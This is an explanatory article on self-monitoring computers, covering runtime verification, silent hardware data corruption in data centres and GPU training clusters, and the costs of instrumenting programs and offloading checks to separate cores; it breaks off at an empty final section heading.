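# Self-Monitoring Computers: Recording What a Machine Has Done and Checking It in a Separate Process

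## What it means for a computer to monitor itself

A self-monitoring computer records what one of its programs has just done and checks that record in a separate process while the program keeps running. The check looks for signs of errors, attacks or, in AI programs that examine their own reasoning, bad inferences. Several fields have developed this idea under different names. Hardware engineers treat it as part of fault tolerance, which keeps a system's service correct even when some of its parts go wrong. In software, it belongs to runtime verification, in which a monitor observes an execution step by step and gives a verdict based on the information it has so far, as Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification*.

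Testing and model checking are older methods that check a program in advance. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs before release, and model checking explores every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the program. A monitor checks only the current run, but it needs no complete model and can check a program whose inner workings nobody has described. A program that has passed a million checks may still go wrong on the next step, and a monitor can detect the failure when it happens.

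### The five parts

Suppose a customer with $500 in a bank account withdraws $80. The new balance should be $420, but faulty hardware in the bank's server gets the subtraction wrong and produces $484. The server doesn't crash or give any warning. Engineers call this kind of error silent data corruption. A system that can catch it has five parts.

The *monitored program* is the server program that does the bank's work. As it runs, it writes a *record*, or log, of entries called events. Here, one event holds the account number, old balance, amount withdrawn and new balance. The *monitor* is the separate process, core or device that reads and checks the record.

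The monitor needs a *rule* to judge by, and the designer's choice of rule affects which mistakes it catches. The rule "A withdrawal must lower the balance" misses the incorrect balance of $484, because $484 is lower than $500. The rule "The new balance must equal the old balance minus the amount" catches the mistake, but it raises a false alarm if the bank takes a $2 fee in the same step, making the correct balance $418.

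The last part is the *response*. The system might freeze the account, repeat the subtraction elsewhere, stop the program or call a human operator. A monitor without a response still has some value because someone can read its reports afterwards, but it doesn't protect customers in the meantime.

The record limits what any rule can detect. If the server logged only new balances, $484 would look like any other balance, and no monitor could flag it. In Bollig's general form of the problem, a system emits the signal *p* at every step, and at one step it may also suffer an error *e* that the observer cannot see. The observer receives the same endless sequence of *p* whether or not the error occurs, so the error is undetectable from that record.

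### The machine underneath

A processor runs programs by carrying out *instructions*, which are small steps such as "load this number" or "subtract that one". A *core* is the part of a processor that works through one stream of instructions. According to Dive into Systems' *Introduction*, laptops, smartphones and even credit-card-sized computers now have several cores and can execute several programs at once. A monitor can therefore run on its own core at the same time as the program it watches.

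The core does its arithmetic in *registers*, a few storage slots inside it. One special register, the program counter, holds the location of the next instruction. *Memory* is far larger and slower, and holds the instructions and data of every running program. *Caches* sit between the registers and memory and keep fast copies of what the core has used recently. Dive into Systems' *The Memory Hierarchy* describes the usual layout as a tiny level-one cache close to the core's arithmetic circuits, a larger level two farther away, and often a level three that several cores share. Access takes about 1 nanosecond at level one and 10–15 nanoseconds at level three, according to *Memory hierarchy*, a University of Vermont teaching page. The shared level matters for monitoring because one core can leave events there for another to read without going through main memory.

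To process the withdrawal, the core loads 500 into one register and 80 into another, subtracts, and stores the result. The correct result is 420, or 110100100 in binary, but one flipped digit has changed it to 111100100, which is 484. The store instruction then copies the wrong value from the register into the cache and eventually into memory, just as it would have copied the correct one.

The *operating system* is the software that manages the hardware and decides which programs run when. It handles each running program as a *process*. *The Abstraction* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) describes a process by its machine state, which includes the memory it can address, the contents of its registers and the files it has open. The operating system can stop a process by saving its registers and resume it later by restoring them. A *checkpoint* saves more of the program's state, so that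 the program can restart from that point after an error.

An *interrupt* is a signal that halts whatever a core is doing and starts a routine in the operating system. The most important one for self-monitoring comes from a timer that fires every few milliseconds. *Mechanism* (2019) explains why it is necessary. Early Macintosh systems relied on each process to give up the processor voluntarily, so when one fell into an endless loop, the user had to reboot the machine. Without a timer interrupt, a monitor that shares a core with a looping program would not get a turn to run.

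### Why a separate process

Powell (2019), in *Artificial Consciousness and Security*, proposes self-monitoring as one of three criteria for a weak form of artificial consciousness. To meet it, a program must be able to check all the registers or variables it uses, the instruction it is executing, and the history of both. Powell concedes that no program can do all of this at once, because the registers that carry out the check are themselves in use. Instead, a program can archive its past states and inspect them after a delay, or a second process can watch the first and set a flag in one of its registers when it misbehaves. Powell describes a design but reports no implementation, so the paper is evidence about what is possible in principle, not about how well it works.

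Powell also observes that a program cannot in general determine whether it is stuck in an endless loop, since that would solve Turing's halting problem. The same limit applies to any program that checks arbitrary others, including a separate monitor. But a separate monitor can keep running while the first program loops, so it can apply a cruder rule that will sometimes be wrong, such as treating two seconds without an update as a sign of trouble.

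Running the monitor in a separate process also gives it some protection. *The Kernel Abstraction* explains that a process needs the operating system's permission to access another process's memory. A server program that starts writing to the wrong places will therefore not normally overwrite its monitor. But both processes depend on the same operating system, and if they take turns on the same core, a defect in that core that spoiled the server's subtraction may spoil the monitor's in the same way. The monitor would then also compute 484 and would not detect the error.

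### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, people use "fault", "error" and "failure" interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines each differently, and the case for monitoring internal state depends on these distinctions.

A *fault* is the cause, which in the account server is a defect in one core's subtraction circuit. The defect lies dormant for most pairs of numbers but becomes active for this one. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, in this case the value 484, first in a register and then in memory. A *failure* occurs when the service departs from correct service, as when the server shows the customer a balance of $484 or approves a later withdrawal of $450 from an account that holds $420.

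A check of internal state can catch an error before it causes a failure. If the monitor compares 484 with 420 before the server acts on the balance, the customer never notices the error. Checking only the server's final output would leave much less time, because the wrong value is already on its way out.

Many errors never become failures because, as Avižienis and colleagues explain, the program may never use the bad value or may overwrite it first. If a nightly job recalculates every balance from the list of transactions, it will replace the incorrect 484 with 420, and no one will have known of the problem. This is a slight drawback for internal checks, since a monitor that catches every error will also trigger responses to errors that would have done no harm. These alarms aren't false, but each one still requires a restart or an operator's attention.

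Whether an event is called a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The wrong subtraction is a failure of the core when seen from outside it, but a fault for the server program that depends on the core. If the server passes the wrong balance to a program that prints statements, the server has failed and the printing program has an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues call this a chain of threats. A monitor can break the chain at any link, though this is usually easier near the beginning.

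Besides broken hardware, the scheme covers programming mistakes, which are internal faults, and attacks, which are malicious external faults. An attack can do harm only by exploiting a vulnerability, which is itself an internal fault. The scheme also covers the case where a program meets its specification but the specification is wrong. A monitor whose rule comes from that same specification will not detect the error.

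### Waiting for the verdict, or running on

*On Synchronous and Asynchronous Monitor Instrumentation for Actor-based systems* (Cassar and Francalanza, 2015) defines two kinds of check. In a *synchronous* check, the program sends an event to the monitor and pauses until the monitor acknowledges it. In an *asynchronous* check, the program places the event in a buffer, a waiting area in memory, and keeps running while the monitor works through the buffer at its own pace.

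A synchronous check stops the bad balance from spreading beyond the place where it first appeared, but each update now takes as long as the subtraction and the check together. Cassar and Francalanza also point out that if the monitor fails to answer or enters an endless loop, it stops the program it was meant to protect.

An asynchronous check removes most of the waiting, although the program still spends some time writing events. The program keeps running while the monitor checks each event, and the delay between an event and the result of its check is called the *lag*. Suppose the server makes 10,000 updates a second and the lag is 20 milliseconds. By the time the monitor reports the bad subtraction, the server has made another 200 updates. Most of them concern other customers and are harmless. The danger lies in a second withdrawal from the same account, or in any message that has already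 left the machine, because the bank can correct a number in memory far more easily than it can recover cash.

The monitor must also check events as fast as they arrive. If it can check only 9,000 of those 10,000 events a second, then after one minute it has a backlog of 60,000 events and will take almost seven seconds to reach the newest one.

Several compromises lie between the two extremes. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) arranges them on a spectrum and illustrates each with the rule that a user must log in before making a transaction.

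| Who waits | When | What happens to a transaction without a login |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system | At every event | The monitor catches it while everything stands still |
| The component that produced the event | At every event | The monitor catches it while that component stands still |
| Components the designer selects | At points the designer selects | The monitor catches it at the next such point |
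| The component that produced the event | Only at events that could break the rule | The monitor catches it at once; logins never wait |
| Nobody | Never | The monitor reports it after the component has moved on |

The fourth row suits the account server well. Subtractions can run ahead of the monitor, and the server waits only before it pays out money or confirms a balance. Cassar and Francalanza built such a hybrid and tried it on Yaws, a web server written in the programming language Erlang. Asynchronous monitoring added substantially less overhead than synchronous monitoring, and the hybrid's overhead stayed close to the asynchronous level while it still caught the chosen violations in time. Erlang programs consist of many small processes that exchange messages without waiting for one another, which favours asynchronous monitoring, so the reduction in overhead may not be as large in programs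 built differently.

Detection can lag even when the monitor is fast, because some errors leave no visible trace when they occur. Bollig describes a system that suffers a hidden error, looks normal for a while, and then switches to a signal that it never gives when healthy. The monitor will eventually detect every such error, but there is no fixed limit *D* on the number of steps this takes. Until the signal changes, the only justified verdict is "inconclusive", which is why Bollig's monitors have three verdicts: true, false and undecided. The account server would have the same problem if its record left out the amounts withdrawn and a bad balance came to light only when a customer complained. Shortening that delay would take a fuller record rather than a faster monitor.

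With the full record and a wait before payment, the server can undo the bad subtraction. The core produces 484, and the server stores it, adds an event to the buffer and goes on to other customers. Some milliseconds later, the monitor reads the event, subtracts 80 from 500 on a different core, gets 420 and reports a violation. The server has not yet released the cash or the receipt. It restores the old balance of $500 from a checkpoint, a step called rollback, and repeats the withdrawal. If the first core gives 484 again, the fault is probably permanent and the operator should take that core out of service. If it gives 420, the cause may have been a passing disturbance, such as a burst of radiation, and the core may be sound.

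### The designer's questions

Anyone who builds or evaluates a self-monitoring computer faces six questions, and each answer narrows the choices for the next.

1. **What must the monitor catch?** A flipped digit, a programming mistake and a thief who alters balances leave different traces, and a monitor for one may be blind to the others.
2. **How will the system record events?** The program can report its own events through extra instructions, which slow it down, or the hardware can capture them.
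3. **How will the monitor check them?** It can repeat the work and compare results, as in the story above, or test the record against rules that are cheaper to apply.
4. **How late may the verdict come?** For a balance in memory, a second may do. For cash leaving a machine, the check has to finish first.
5. **What protects the monitor?** Avižienis and colleagues insist that mechanisms for tolerating faults need protection against faults themselves, and an intruder who can edit the record has no need to defeat the rule.
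6. **How much has reliability improved?** The bank needs to know the monitor's coverage, meaning the fraction of errors of a stated kind that it detects, along with its false alarms and the time it costs. It also has to count the failures that the monitor, as one more component that can break, brings with it.

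## Deciding which failures the monitor must catch

Most failures a monitor might have to catch fall into four classes: hardware faults, software bugs, intrusions, and bad reasoning by otherwise sound code. The bank's account server can suffer all four.

### What each failure leaves in the record

Faulty hardware puts a wrong value into an otherwise normal sequence of events. The server ran the right instructions in the right order, and only the number 484 is wrong. A monitor can find the error by repeating the subtraction or by applying a rule that relates the new balance to the old one.

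Checksums and error-correcting codes are little help here. They add a few digits computed from the data, so that a later reader can tell whether the data have changed. But if a processor gets the result wrong before it computes those digits, they will match the wrong result, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*. The server would store 484 with a valid checksum. A rule that only checks whether a result is plausible can also fail. On the faulty processors that Wang and colleagues examined, 99.9% of the errors in 64-bit fractional numbers changed the value by less than 0.02%, which is too small for such a rule to catch.

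With a software bug, the record shows the program following its code exactly. Suppose the programmer forgot that withdrawals abroad carry a $2 fee. The server logs a new balance of $420 when it should be $418, and repeating the subtraction on any core gives $420 again. To catch the error, the monitor needs a rule from outside the program, such as the bank's table of fees.

Other bugs are easy to notice because they crash the program. When Rockset, a database system at OpenAI, crashes, it logs a stack trace (a list of the function calls in progress) and saves a snapshot of its state for engineers to study.

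However, a defective core can crash a sound program, so a crash alone doesn't show whether the hardware or the software is at fault. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tells the two apart using crashes of the kernel, the central part of the operating system. Google might suspect a core if, within 30 days, the machine has at least five such crashes, at least 80% of them occur on that core, and they involve at least three different functions. A software bug tends to crash the same function on any core that runs it, while a hardware defect usually affects many functions on one core. Further tests found silent corruption in over 70% of the cores that this rule picked out. Fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest remained undecided.

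Different attacks leave different traces. An attacker who exploits a memory bug may make a function return to code that never called it, and a record of calls and returns will show the mismatch. A thief who logs in with a stolen password produces only permitted events, so the monitor would need a rule about the customer's usual behaviour. Repeating the work rarely reveals an intrusion, because the second run processes the same malicious input and is usually compromised in the same way. An intruder with enough control may also alter the log.

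A program can reach a wrong conclusion even when the hardware computes correctly and every line of code does what its programmer intended. Suppose the bank uses a program to judge whether a payment is fraudulent. It receives a payment from Lisbon, infers that the customer is on holiday and approves it, although the same card was used to buy groceries in Chicago ten minutes earlier. No monitor can find this mistake if the record holds only the word "approved", but if the record also holds the evidence and the inference, a monitor can apply the rule that nobody gets from Chicago to Lisbon in ten minutes.

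The table sets each class against four kinds of check. A dash means that the check will normally miss the failure.

| Class of failure | Repeat on the same core | Repeat on another core | Test the record against a rule | Test the hardware at intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hardware | Often works, because many defects come and go | Works, unless both cores share the defect | Works if the error is large enough to break the rule | Finds some defects, after a delay |
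| Software bug | — | — | Works if the rule doesn't contain the same mistake | — |
| Intrusion | — | — | Works if the attack involves a forbidden or unusual event | — |
| Bad reasoning | — | — | Works if the record includes the evidence and the inference | — |

The dashes under repetition are there because running a buggy program twice usually gives the same wrong answer twice. A bug that depends on timing or on stray data in memory may give different answers. So may an AI program that makes random choices, but a difference between two of its answers doesn't show which one is wrong.

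Rules can catch failures in all four classes, but someone has to think of the rules first. Repeating a computation doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it can take as much work as the original and is mainly useful against hardware faults, so it is worth doing only if those faults are common.

### How common silent hardware errors are

Engineers used to attribute silent errors mainly to cosmic rays. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier studies modelled about one fault per million devices, whereas Meta has found about one affected device per thousand in its data centres.

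Meta and Google first published their findings in 2021. In Meta's case, a faulty processor computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, which caused a database to lose rows. Google's report, *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), described short-lived computation errors that factory tests had not detected. It described these errors as dangerous because most system software relies on each core either working correctly or stopping. Neither company gave an exact rate. Wang and colleagues quote Meta as finding hundreds of affected processors in hundreds of thousands of machines, and Google as finding a few bad cores per several thousand machines.

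A firmer estimate comes from Alibaba's cloud division, where Wang and colleagues ran 633 of the chip manufacturer's test programs on more than one million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months. They found that 3.61 in every 10,000 processors silently corrupted data, and the manufacturer confirmed every faulty processor they reported. The rate varied between chip designs, from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, and newer designs were no better than older ones.

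Google's later figures are higher. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million pass the factory's tests but prove defective during their lifetimes. That is at least ten times the industry's target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, though the rate ranges from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms.

The figure of 1,000 is the more reliable of the two. It rests on extensive tests of replaced chips, and Mitra and colleagues treat their counts of such chips as a lower bound because the tests are incomplete. The figure of 5,000 is estimated from replacements, and nobody fully diagnosed most of the chips involved. Google sent a selected few back to the vendors, who could not reproduce any problem in 36% of them. Alibaba's rate is about a third of Google's, which may reflect different chips or different tests, but both rates are hundreds of times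 higher than one per million.

It is harder to say how often a defective chip makes a mistake. Mitra and colleagues ran many tests on processors known to corrupt data and found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 51 days. Wang and colleagues reran individual tests on processors that had already failed them. In just over half of these processor-test pairs, the error recurred more than once a minute. The two results are compatible if most programs never trigger a given defect and a few trigger it constantly.

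### Testing machines at intervals

The obvious response is to test every machine from time to time and remove the bad ones. Dixit and colleagues compare two ways of doing this at Meta, using about three years of data on one family of processor defects. A tool called Fleetscanner runs minutes-long tests while a machine is out of service for an upgrade or repair. Another, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds alongside the machine's normal work.

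| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | About 68 million in its lifetime | About 2.5 billion a month |
| Share of all detected defects that it found | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only it found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |

Ripple's short tests found some defects that longer tests could not, because those defects appeared only when the processor switched rapidly between test instructions and ordinary work. The percentages are shares of the defects that at least one tool detected, so a defect that neither tool detected does not lower either score.

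Passing even a thorough test is weak evidence that a device will keep working. In one of Meta's experiments, engineers ran the same computation on one device every day. The device gave the right answer for six months and then began to fail.

A processor can also do a lot of damage between tests. Alibaba tests its machines every three months, but one faulty processor there caused 26 false reports of invalid data in about four and a half hours. Testing more often would take a lot of processor time, since a full round takes 10.55 hours per processor. Much of that time is wasted, because in one group of tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 tests had never found anything. Wang and colleagues built a system called Farron that favours tests that have found errors before and warms up the processor first. It cut a round to 1.02 hours and found a larger share of the known errors. However,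 they evaluated it on only six processors, all of which they already knew were faulty.

The companies report different results for testing before deployment. Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors before they entered service. For one widely used Google platform, a few days of tests after installation found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found 29%, crash records and similar warning signs found 49%, and checks inside application software found the last 10%. Part of the gap comes from what each company counted. Alibaba's 90% is a share of the processors that its tests caught, while Google also counted machines that passed the tests and were found to be defective later, so Google's figures are the better guide to how many defective machines testing misses. Google's figures also include defects that cause crashes rather than silent errors.

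### Why the same instruction can give different answers

Tests miss so much because many defects appear only under particular conditions. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consistent from inconsistent errors. A core with a consistent error would compute 500 − 80 as 484 every time, while one with an inconsistent error might give the correct 420 one time and 484 the next for the same instruction and inputs.

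A permanent defect can behave this way, as Vavelidou and colleagues show on a simulated processor with a single fault. Processors save time by starting an instruction before earlier ones have finished, and a control signal indicates when the new instruction's input is ready. In the simulation, this signal is stuck at "ready". The program loads two numbers from memory and multiplies them, then multiplies them again. The first multiplication starts too early and uses a zero in place of a number that hasn't arrived yet. By the time the second one starts, the number has arrived, so the answer is correct even though the fault is still present.

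In a real chip, the conditions also include voltage, temperature and the contents of the caches. Wang and colleagues found one processor that failed a certain test only above 59°C, well within its permitted range, and passed for days at lower temperatures. Another had a bad core that made mistakes only when neighbouring cores were busy. The cores shared a cooling device, so work on the others heated the bad one.

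A core that always gets a certain subtraction wrong will fail any factory test that includes it, but a core that gets it wrong only in rare circumstances may pass. Defects that rarely cause errors therefore make up a larger share of the defects in chips that reach customers, and periodic tests can miss them for the same reason. Vavelidou and colleagues took instructions that had failed on 14 defective servers and ran each one in a loop for 100 hours per core, using both the inputs that had originally failed and new ones. Only one server repeated its error. A second repeated its error when they ran short sequences of instructions, and the other 12 needed longer pieces of code, up to a whole program.

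Two studies disagree about what triggers the errors. Wang and colleagues found that failed tests used the defective instruction far more often than passing tests did, which suggests that intensive use brings out the defect. Vavelidou and colleagues tested this explanation on 22 servers whose defects only one test program had caught. In 13 cases, another program used the failing instruction more often without an error. They conclude that the preceding instructions matter more than how often the defective one is used. Their evidence is more direct, because their tool identifies the failing instruction as it fails, whereas Wang and colleagues often had to infer it from which tests failed.

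Comparing results catches a faulty core more easily when its errors are inconsistent. The ITHICA tool rewrites a program so that each suitable instruction runs twice in close succession on the same core, and adds a check that compares the results. Conditions inside the processor change slightly between the two runs, and this often changes the answer. In 24% of detections on the 14 servers, both answers were wrong but different, so the comparison still exposed the fault. A monitor that shares a core with the program it checks is therefore less likely to repeat the core's errors than one might expect.

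Vavelidou and colleagues tried the tool on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or known to be defective. When they added it to Google's own test programs, its comparisons caught 89 bad servers, 39% more than the 64 caught by the programs' built-in checks of their final output. Ordinary programs with no built-in checks caught another 11 after the tool rewrote them.

The method can't detect an error that occurs the same way twice, because two identical wrong answers look like a correct result. Six servers failed the built-in checks but passed the comparisons, and consistent errors may explain some of these cases. The servers also came from a pool selected using other tests and warning signs, so the study cannot show how many defects escape every method.

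Comparing every arithmetic instruction slowed programs by an average factor of 2.22. Comparing only every eighth reduced this to 1.56, and the tool still caught every server in the closely studied group that had shown more than one error under full checking. Checking one in eight is suitable only for finding faulty machines, because a single detected error is enough to identify one. A bank that wants to protect every balance can't use this method, because an error in a skipped instruction could corrupt a balance without being detected.

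### Catching errors during language-model training

Training a large language model takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. They work on one job for weeks and constantly exchange results, so a wrong number from one can spread to the rest. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a detector that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University built to check this work as it happens.

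In 35 million GPU hours, AEGIS identified 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure in training. At that average rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. Thirteen of the 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the period, and the rate fell as the operators removed faulty GPUs.

AEGIS flags suspicious results during training with a quick sensor and confirms them later with a slower verifier. The sensor uses two main methods.

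The first method uses checksums to check matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work. For example, if matrix *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. Adding up each row of *B* to get a column of 11 and 15, then multiplying *A* by that column, gives the same totals with less computation: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty GPU had produced 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product would add up to 97 instead of 93, revealing the error.

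Rounding complicates this because training uses 16-bit numbers with only two or three significant digits, so the totals rarely match exactly even on healthy hardware. GPUs add up the products in a more precise 32-bit format and round only at the end, and AEGIS takes its totals before that rounding. In trials with artificial errors, checksums based on the rounded numbers reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger than with AEGIS.

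A related check covers attention, the operation by which a language model weighs the parts of a text against one another. During training, the GPU uses the matrix of these weights, *P*, to turn one table of corrections, *dO*, into another, *dV* = *P*ᵀ*dO*. Because each row of *P* adds up to 1, each column of *dV* must have the same total as the matching column of *dO*.

The second method uses work that the GPUs already do twice. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and compute them again when needed. AEGIS keeps a short fingerprint of each original result and compares it with the fingerprint of the recomputed one. On healthy hardware, the two should match bit for bit. This method accounted for 12 of the 18 incidents, although the comparison with checksums is uneven because the operators applied checksums to only a sample of the work.

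A fingerprint mismatch is enough to prove a fault, but a checksum mismatch may be caused only by rounding. When checksums don't match, the sensor therefore saves the small part of the calculation that looks wrong, and the verifier repeats it while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. If the results differ, AEGIS reports the GPU, and the operators can restart training from the last checkpoint. AEGIS added 0.86% to the running time in production. In smaller trials without sampling, the average overhead was 1.61% or 2.35%, depending on how many of the multiplications the checksums covered.

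Lei and colleagues also ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines that had previously corrupted data. The diagnostics took hours and caught two of them, while AEGIS caught all eight over ten training runs on each. The comparison is biased in AEGIS's favor because all eight machines had passed strict tests before they entered service, so they were the kind such tests tend to miss, and AEGIS had probably exposed many of them originally. An earlier study at ByteDance put the recall of offline diagnostics at about 70%.

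AEGIS also warns about unusual checksums that it has not confirmed. Of 21 such warnings, 11 led to GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from one GPU that remained under suspicion because no offline test could reproduce its errors, and three of the others appeared early in training, when unusual values are normal.

One alarm came from a software bug. A buggy program usually gives the same wrong answer twice, but the training program had read invalid data and written outside its proper area of memory, so the repeated calculation no longer matched the original.

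The operators know of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed. They found it by investigating failed training jobs and by periodically repeating whole training tasks and comparing the results. The GPU's error occurred in a part of the program where AEGIS had no sensors, so the record contained nothing for the verifier to check.

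## Recording in software and what it costs

Recording everything would close gaps like the one that kept AEGIS from finding a faulty GPU, but each event takes time to record. When software does the recording, much of that time is added to the monitored program's running time.

### Making a program report its events

Engineers make a program record its events by adding instructions called *instrumentation*. The simplest way is to add them by hand. At the line in the account server that stores a new balance, a programmer adds a call that records the account number, old balance, amount and new balance. The record then holds exactly what the monitor's rule needs, but if the programmer overlooks one of the places where a balance changes, the monitor can't check the changes made there.

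A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can add the calls automatically at every place that matches a pattern, such as every function call or every write to memory. Java programs ship in an intermediate form called bytecode, so a tool can also add the calls after compilation. Kieker, a monitoring framework that Yang, Reichelt and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Kieker Observability Framework Version 2*, can change the bytecode as the program loads, so it doesn't need the source code.

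Automatic insertion can also leave gaps in the record. To make programs run faster, compilers often replace a call to a short function with a copy of the function's body. Ha, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *A Concurrent Dynamic Analysis Framework for Multicore Hardware*, add their instrumentation after this step, so their record of function calls leaves out the calls that the compiler has removed.

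Tools such as Intel's Pin and DynamoRIO work on a program's binary, its finished machine code, while the program runs. The tool copies a short block of instructions into a separate area of memory, adds recording instructions to the copy, and runs the copy instead of the original. When the program jumps to a block that the tool hasn't yet processed, the tool copies and changes that one too. It keeps the copies, so it doesn't have to process the same code again the next time it runs.

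*LibIHT* (Zhao, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) measured this slowdown on six short Unix commands. Even with no recording, the commands ran 45 to 127 times slower under Pin and 5 to 14 times slower under DynamoRIO. These factors would probably be much lower for longer programs. The commands normally take 4 to 14 milliseconds but all took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds under Pin, which suggests that most of the time went into starting the tool and translating code for the first time. When the tools also recorded each program's path through its code, a larger set of commands ran on average about 250 times slower under DynamoRIO and more than 1,000 times slower under Pin.

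Some platforms have built-in tracing. The Erlang virtual machine, the software layer that runs Erlang programs, can report each time a process starts, ends, sends a message or receives one. This works even for components whose code the bank isn't allowed to change, although the virtual machine still does extra work for each event.

### The price of a complete record

Dynascope, a system for monitoring and debugging programs, is an early example of recording at the finest level of detail. *The Dynascope Directing Server* (Sosič, 1995) describes its tracing mode, which simulates the program one instruction at a time and produces an event for every register or memory location that an instruction changes. The event holds the instruction, its place in the program, the address of the changed location, and the values before and after the change. For the bad subtraction, the event would show a register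 going from 500 to 484, and an earlier event would show another register receiving the 80. Because the events keep the old values, a debugger can use them to run the program backwards.

Sosič measured how much tracing slowed ten small C programs. They ran slower by a factor of about 240 to 270 on a NeXT workstation and 340 to 520 on a Sun. Sending every event to the separate program that examined it raised the factor to roughly 10,000.

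Dynascope offered two ways to reduce the time spent sending events. A *filter*, a small function inside the monitored process, could discard unwanted events and keep only function calls, for example. A *buffer* could collect a few hundred events and send them as one block, which took little more time than sending a single event. Neither reduced the initial slowdown of a few hundredfold, because Dynascope still had to produce each event before discarding or storing it.

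### One event's path to another core

On a processor with several cores, the program and the monitor can share a buffer in memory, so events no longer have to travel through the operating system. Ha and colleagues built such a buffer for Java programs. Suppose the account server uses it and has just stored the balance of 484. To record that number, the server carries out six instructions:

1. Load the address of the next slot in the buffer.
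2. Compare the slot's contents with a special value that means "empty".
3. If they differ, jump to a separate piece of code that deals with exceptions.
4. Write the number into the slot.
5. Add the slot's size, four bytes, to the address.
6. Save the new address for next time.

The monitor, on another core, reads the buffer in chunks of 128 kilobytes. It stays at least one chunk behind the server, checks each event and marks its slot as empty. The server and monitor normally need no coordination beyond the server's comparison in step 2. If the slot isn't empty, either the server has reached the end of the buffer and goes back to the start, or the monitor has fallen behind and the server has to wait.

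The six instructions are the most visible overhead. Two of them read from memory and two write to it. An event with four numbers needs four slots unless the programmer packs the numbers together.

Cache traffic can add more overhead. A core's private caches hold memory in small blocks called *cache lines*. If the server writes to a line while the monitor is reading it, the hardware passes the line back and forth, which slows both cores. Keeping the monitor a chunk behind avoids this. Ha and colleagues compared their buffer with FastForward, a queue whose reader checks for new events one at a time. For path profiling, which counts the routes a program takes through its functions, their buffer's overhead was 41% lower on average.

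The overhead also depends on which cores the two programs use. When Ha and colleagues forced them onto cores that shared no cache, the events had to pass through main memory, and the average overhead of path profiling rose from about 50% to about 250%.

The remaining delay comes from waiting for space in a full buffer. Their standard two-megabyte buffer holds about 524,000 four-byte events. If the server writes a million more events a second than the monitor can check, the buffer fills in about half a second, and from then on the server runs at the monitor's pace. A larger buffer can absorb a longer burst but won't prevent delays if the monitor is too slow on average.

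Waiting can also cause a deadlock, in which two parts of a system wait for each other forever. Java occasionally pauses all of a program's threads to reclaim unused memory. If the monitor triggers a pause while the server is waiting for the monitor, and the server doesn't respond to the pause request, neither can continue. The framework's waiting code therefore keeps checking for these requests.

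### A cost model

A simple model shows when a separate monitor is worth having. Let *f* be the share of the program's instructions that the system monitors, *r* the number of instructions needed to record one of them, and *h* the number needed to check it. If the program does its own checking, which engineers call checking *in line*, the slowdown is

1 + *f*(*r* + *h*).

Now suppose that *n* other cores do the checking and can divide it evenly. The program still spends 1 + *fr* on its own work and the recording, while each monitor core spends *fh*/*n*. The slower side sets the pace, so the slowdown is the larger of

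1 + *fr* and *fh*/*n*.

For example, let *f* = 0.4, *r* = 4 and *h* = 20:

| Where the check runs | Program's time | Time on each monitor core | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line | 10.6 | — | 10.6 |
| One monitor core | 2.6 | 8 | 8 |
| Two monitor cores | 2.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Four monitor cores | 2.6 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Eight monitor cores | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 |

Moving the check elsewhere does not remove the work of recording. After the fourth monitor core, adding more makes no difference, and the designer has to record fewer events or reduce the work of recording each one. If recording took six instructions, as it does with the shared buffer, instead of four, the limit would be 3.4. Log-based architectures and processor tracing are attempts to reduce *r* by recording in hardware.

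The model treats all instructions as equally fast and ignores cache traffic. It also assumes that the check divides evenly among cores, but whether it does depends on the rule. If the rule requires a login before a transaction, a monitor can send different customers' withdrawals to different cores but has to check each customer's events in order. The model also slightly underrates in-line checking, which can often use values already in registers without writing them to a buffer.

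Ha and colleagues use a more detailed model that includes communication overhead. Under this model, when a single monitor core is the bottleneck, making the check heavier doesn't increase the time saved by moving it to that core. In the example, one monitor core saves 10.6 − 8 = 2.6, which is the time the program needs for its own work and recording. If *h* were 200, the slowdown would fall only from 82.6 to 80.

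Their measurements broadly fit this pattern. They tested five kinds of analysis on standard Java test programs and three generations of Intel processor. The lightest analysis counted how often each function ran, and moving it to another core made the programs 0.1% to 7% slower than doing it in line. For call graphs, which also record which function called which, using a separate core cut the overhead by about half on the two newer processors. The heaviest analysis simulated a processor cache and took roughly ten times as long as the program. Moving it to a separate core saved 73% to 193% of the program's normal running time, but the monitored programs were still several times slower than normal. Savings above 100% are possible because in-line analysis also competes with the program for the same cache and registers.

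### In-line and separate monitors compared

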